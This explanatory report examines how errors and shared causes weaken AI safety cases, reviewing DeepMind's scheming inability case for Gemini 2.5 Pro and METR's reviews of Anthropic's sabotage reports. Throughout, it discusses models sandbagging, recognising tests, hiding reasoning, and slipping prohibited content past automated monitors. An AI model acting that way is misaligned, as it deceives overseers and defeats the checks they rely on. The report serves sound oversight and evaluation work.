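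Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, stress that such failures can undo the benefit of having backups. A standard way to estimate their effect is the beta-factor model, which Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted to software in digital control systems. If β is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and *p* is its failure rate, then two components fail together with probability

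$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)p\big]^2$$

With *p* at 10% and β at 0.3, this is 3% + 0.49%, or about 3.5%. Further tests with the same shared cause could reduce the 0.49% but not the 3%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail under the same conditions.

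Overlapping failures therefore raise confidence in a chain of claims that must all hold, because several doubts are the same doubt, but they lower confidence in a set of backups, because one fault can defeat them all.

Two evaluations with different tasks can still have a lot in common. They may run on the same harness or share faulty grading code, as some tasks in the draft of Harbor-Index did. Or the same team may have failed to find a good prompt for either one.

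A grader model shared across tests is a particular concern in an inability argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A developer that uses an older model to grade a newer, more capable one could therefore understate the new model's ability on every test.

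Using a different model as the second grader may not help much, because models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

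A safety case can also be overconfident when none of its evidence contains a mistake, because the evidence can share an assumption. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If a reader treats the papers as independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, which would make all ten papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 2%, roughly 80 times as high.

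A model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them would also create a common cause. Kaur argues that if a single strategy determines the model's behaviour in every test, adding tests can't provide more information than that strategy allows.

β is hard to estimate. Two tests that each fail 10% of the time would fail together in 3.5 of every 100 cases, instead of the 1 expected if they failed independently. Telling those rates apart would take a few hundred cases in which someone knew the truth, far more than developers have. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

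Developers can instead design the second test to depend on as little of the first as possible. Ord and colleagues praise the Large Hadron Collider's analysis of black holes for doing this. It gave three arguments, each meant to apply if the one before it failed. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and nature would already have produced harmful ones. If that was wrong too, the long survival of dense stars would show that such black holes consume matter too slowly to threaten the Earth. For a cyber evaluation, a comparable second test might be a trial in which people attack a practice network with and without the model's help, and experts grade the results. That trial would not depend on the first test's harness, tasks or grader, though a model that hid its ability could still cause both tests to underestimate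 it.

### Base rates from the wrong reference class

Critics can object that published error rates come from the wrong reference class (the group of past cases used to judge a new one), because most were measured on research papers and public benchmarks. An evaluation used to decide whether to release a model may have a larger budget and more careful staff. It may also have more serious errors, since outsiders can't inspect it.

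The objection has merit, because error rates differ so much between classes that anyone free to choose the class could support almost any conclusion. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so they cite rates from other fields: dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals, flaws in about 11% of statistical results in two leading journals, and errors in about 88% of audited spreadsheets.

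A reader who rejects every available reference class still has to use some number, and leaving the chance of error out of a safety case amounts to setting it to zero. A better response is to try several classes and see whether the decision changes. In the worked example, raising the base rate from 10% to 60% makes the overall risk about 4.5 times as high. At a base rate of 1%, the overall risk is about 1 in 8,300, close enough to the stated 1 in 10,000 that the correction hardly matters. The objection would therefore succeed if someone showed that noticeable errors affect only about 1% of such evaluations.

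A developer could look for that evidence by having outsiders audit a random sample of its own past evaluations. These would be a much closer match than published papers, but there would be few of them. Even if a perfect audit of 30 evaluations found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. A sensible estimate would start from the broader error rates and give more weight to the developer's own record as it grows.

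### False precision

Another objection is that the product of several guesses looks like a measurement. The 1 in 1,400 in the worked example has this problem. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend numerical confidence mainly for less critical systems and doubt that reliable absolute figures are often achievable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that weighing evidence with probabilities was valuable but that the resulting numbers were not directly useful.

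Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This may make the estimates more repeatable without making them more accurate, because the models could agree closely and still be wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between people. By the formula for correlated judges, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

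Avoiding probabilities also creates problems. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts defeaters, so that 7|8 means the developer has resolved seven of eight. The count does not distinguish a trivial doubt from a fatal one. Words such as "high" and "medium" need rules for combining them, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 15 to 25 claims held with high confidence might together yield medium confidence. If combining 20 such claims reduces confidence to 70%, each "high" must mean about 98%, a probability that nobody has had to justify.

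*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, often drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. They have to, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make rough estimates, but not to report them as exact. A developer could report the result of the worked example as "probably between 1 in 200 and 1 in 6,000" and explain that most of the range comes from uncertainty about what a dangerous model would do.

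Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the report's figure is right, the overall estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. In the worked example, however, a 90% chance that the correction is wrong gives a risk of about 1 in 6,200, less than twice the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000. A reader who distrusts the method that much could reasonably keep the developer's figure.

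## What reviews of safety cases have found

Outside reviewers have examined several published safety arguments for leading AI models. They found some faults in the tests, but most of their objections were to the conclusions developers drew from the scores.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had goals that nobody intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, from April 2026, reports on a review of that argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

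### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without the people overseeing it noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. In the second branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. If *H* is severe harm, *S* is stealth and *A* is awareness, the argument is

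$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the case depends on whether both premises are true.

The first premise relies on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks missed a harmful change that nobody had tried to hide.

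The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, while DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single accepted change can do damage on that scale. A model able to make such a change might not need exceptional stealth.

The reviewers had to set their own threshold because DeepMind had not defined severe harm. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and permissions. They drew up a plausible deployed system with 11 components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. The other components could supply some of what the model lacks.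 For example, stored notes from earlier sessions could give it facts about its deployment that it would otherwise have to work out.

The reviewers applied the standards for a case that supports a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case that way or published it as research. Some of their complaints concern structure and notation. They judged the case by the rules of Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests, and said the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field.

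### From a low score to a claim about deployment

DeepMind supports the second branch with 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. To weigh this evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results *E* would be if a claim *C* were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

They reported their answers in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and because the tests overlap.

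| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini lacks that ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. A third test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it without lacking stealth. The reviewers counted the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, although that test may measure persuasion more than stealth.

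Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model that lacks awareness is twice as likely to fail each distinct test as a model that has it, and a reader starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. Eleven independent failures would leave a 0.05% chance that the model has awareness, but three would leave an 11% chance.

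The review lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named. By a rough count, only four of the 20 concern the scores, the human results used for comparison or the pass mark. The other 16 concern what the tests represent, how Google would deploy and oversee the model, or how broad the main claim is. Those 16 would remain even if every grader and harness worked perfectly, so benchmark error rates give no information about most of the defeaters.

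The count doesn't show how serious each doubt is. It probably also understates faults in the tests themselves, because the reviewers worked mainly from published documents. They checked the logic, read the cited literature and looked for other routes to harm, but they did not rerun the evaluations, so they would be unlikely to find a grader that rejects correct answers.

### A table of eighteen defeaters

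In August 2026 a team that included two of the same reviewers tried to reuse DeepMind's argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. The company wants a Gemini coding agent to write its software. Its safety case must show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. A single death or a loss of more than $10 million counts as unacceptable.

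The team kept DeepMind's inability argument and added two kinds of controls: physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. It then listed 18 defeaters: 11 against the inability argument, 4 against the controls and 3 against the case as a whole. The table gives the six the team rated highly severe and two it rated moderate.

| Defeater | What it challenges | Severity |
|---|---|---|
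| The agent may act faster than people can respond | Controls | High |
| The properties that make the code checks effective may fail together | Controls | High |
| The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour | Inability | High for this branch |
| Both inability claims rely on the same kind of test | Inability | High |
| Tools, memory and context may add stealth that the tested model lacked | Inability | High |
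| Working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways | Whole case | High |
| Human results are noisy, and the comparison is reversed on two of five tasks | Inability | Moderate |
| Nobody has derived the target of 1 in 10,000 | Whole case | Moderate |

One of the 18 no longer applied because the team had replaced the assumption it challenged, and none of the other 17 had a full answer. In the scenario, nearly all the evidence for the controls was still missing, and the company went from considering whether to deploy the agent to considering whether to fund more work on the controls.

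The team concluded that RobotCorp should drop the inability argument. A customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight with it, and a case that rules out only billion-dollar disasters is little help to a company that can't accept even one death. The team also expects inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. The trial builds on the earlier review and shares two of its authors, so it doesn't independently confirm that review's findings.

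### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage. Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of sabotage from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low but not fully negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

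Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed staff and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and how much training might have affected the model's written reasoning. Even so, METR had to accept many of the answers without verifying them.

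METR accepted the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks. It disputed part of a second claim, that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic had not said precisely which tasks it meant, and METR thought that simple thoughts, such as recognising a test, might never appear in the written reasoning. An earlier version of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues before publishing its report.

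The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March, and again accepted the main conclusion (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Of the 15 claims it rated, METR agreed with 10, mostly agreed with 4 and was uncertain about 1. It found significant problems in the reasoning behind 7 of the 15, but did not think any of them overturned the conclusion.

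METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected models to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there could be more.

Its other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR did not expect to detect worrying new abilities reliably. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises a similar doubt about another Anthropic report and cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Less than five months before the March review, METR had accepted that Opus 4's abilities were limited. The argument from limited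 abilities became harder to support as the models improved.

Anthropic also told METR privately about two faults. The first was in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Problems with the method had probably led Anthropic to overstate Opus 4.6's ability to do this. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. The second fault was that an automated scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had people review the missed environments, which removed much of METR's concern.

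METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence. Outside reviewers also depend on the developer to find its own errors. In April, a month after METR's review, Anthropic disclosed the training error that had exposed the written reasoning of Opus 4.6 and other models to reward code.

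A reviewer's independence also depends on who can stop publication. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required approval for some reports, but says that the pilot project behind the report "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

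### How much evaluations can support

According to the review of DeepMind's case, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing a black box (a system whose inner workings the testers can't interpret) is not enough on its own for a high-stakes decision. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this through testing would take about three billion independent trials without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. Even a target of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials.

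The review adds that a test shows only what a model did. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Tests for stealth are also useful only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat them. In other industries, engineers combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and evidence about how the system was designed and built. Feakins and colleagues suggest that for frontier AI, evidence about design could include changes to training that limit a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

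DeepMind acknowledged many of the weaknesses in its case. It noted that a model might have superhuman skill in coding or cybersecurity, act faster than people can follow, or get more chances to cause harm than an employee would. Oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of staff, partly because strong oversight costs money. The tests might be too hard or too specific, so failing them would reveal little about real sabotage. The results might be wrong or reflect poor elicitation, and the human results were few and noisy. DeepMind still expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

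Developers try to make up for the limits of testing. DeepMind uses alert thresholds meant to leave enough margin that, if a model stays below them, its successors should not reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It also limited the scheming case to Gemini's immediate successors within four months. Anthropic combines simulated scenarios with studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its use and tests by outsiders. It also describes which future models its conclusions cover and has published new reports as its models changed.

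These measures help, but a short time limit is reliable only if the forecast behind it is. At METR's January 2026 estimate of a 131-day doubling time, time horizons grow by nearly 90% in four months. Stealth may grow more slowly or more quickly. The reviewers also note that developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that the case assumes are missing, because planning and situational awareness make a model more useful. They want the case to expire when a measured ability or the deployment changes, even within the four months.

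DeepMind's case relies on less varied evidence than Anthropic's. Both of its claims that the model lacks an ability depend on behavioural tests, so sandbagging could make both look true. Studies of the model's internal workings could in principle expose sandbagging, so they would be more valuable as additional evidence than more behavioural tests.

The requirement for billions of trials applies most directly to estimates of how often a rare failure occurs. In an inability argument, a modest number of tests may be good evidence that a model can't carry out an attack, if they show that it can't carry out an easy step that every version of the attack requires. But the step must really be necessary, and the model must have performed as well as it could in the tests. The reviewers question both assumptions in DeepMind's case. Evaluations therefore provide the most support when a model fails at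 tasks far easier than causing the harm in question, and much less when it may detect that it is being tested.

### What to ask a developer about errors

The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that developers disclose the full design of each evaluation, including the prompts, tools, scaffolding, success criteria and measures against sandbagging. They also ask for sample logs, examples of failures and a statement of what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Most of this describes how the evaluation was supposed to work, but a reviewer also needs a record of the problems that occurred in it to judge how likely the result is to be wrong.

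| Ask about | Details to request | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections made | Cause, date, how the developer found the error, and the score before and after | Whether the developer mostly finds errors that made the model look dangerous |
| Checks run | Share of tasks covered, recall for understating errors, and whether the developer chose the checks before seeing scores | How much a clean check should reduce doubt |
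| Reruns | Every run, including discarded ones, the reason for each rerun and the rule for choosing which result to report | Whether repeated attempts pushed a borderline score below the threshold |
| Known open faults | Broken tasks, timeouts, missing logs and failed scans that remain | Whether the safety margin is wide enough to cover them |

A developer can calculate a worst-case score for an evaluation with known faults that haven't been fixed. Suppose a model solves 160 of 400 cyber challenges, a score of 40%, and the danger threshold is 50%. If 16 of the challenges it failed have known faults, counting all 16 as successes raises the score to 44%, still below the threshold. If 40 of the failed challenges had faults, the worst-case score would reach the threshold, and the developer would have to repair and rerun those challenges before relying on the result.

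Some of these details may have to stay confidential. In that case, the reviewers suggest that the developer say publicly that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. Anthropic told METR privately about the failed scan but left it out of its own report, so the public could read about it only because METR mentioned it. A developer can usually publish the size and direction of an error without revealing the test questions. A reviewer with access to the raw logs should also check a random sample of entries in the error record, because a record that the developer compiled alone can contain errors.
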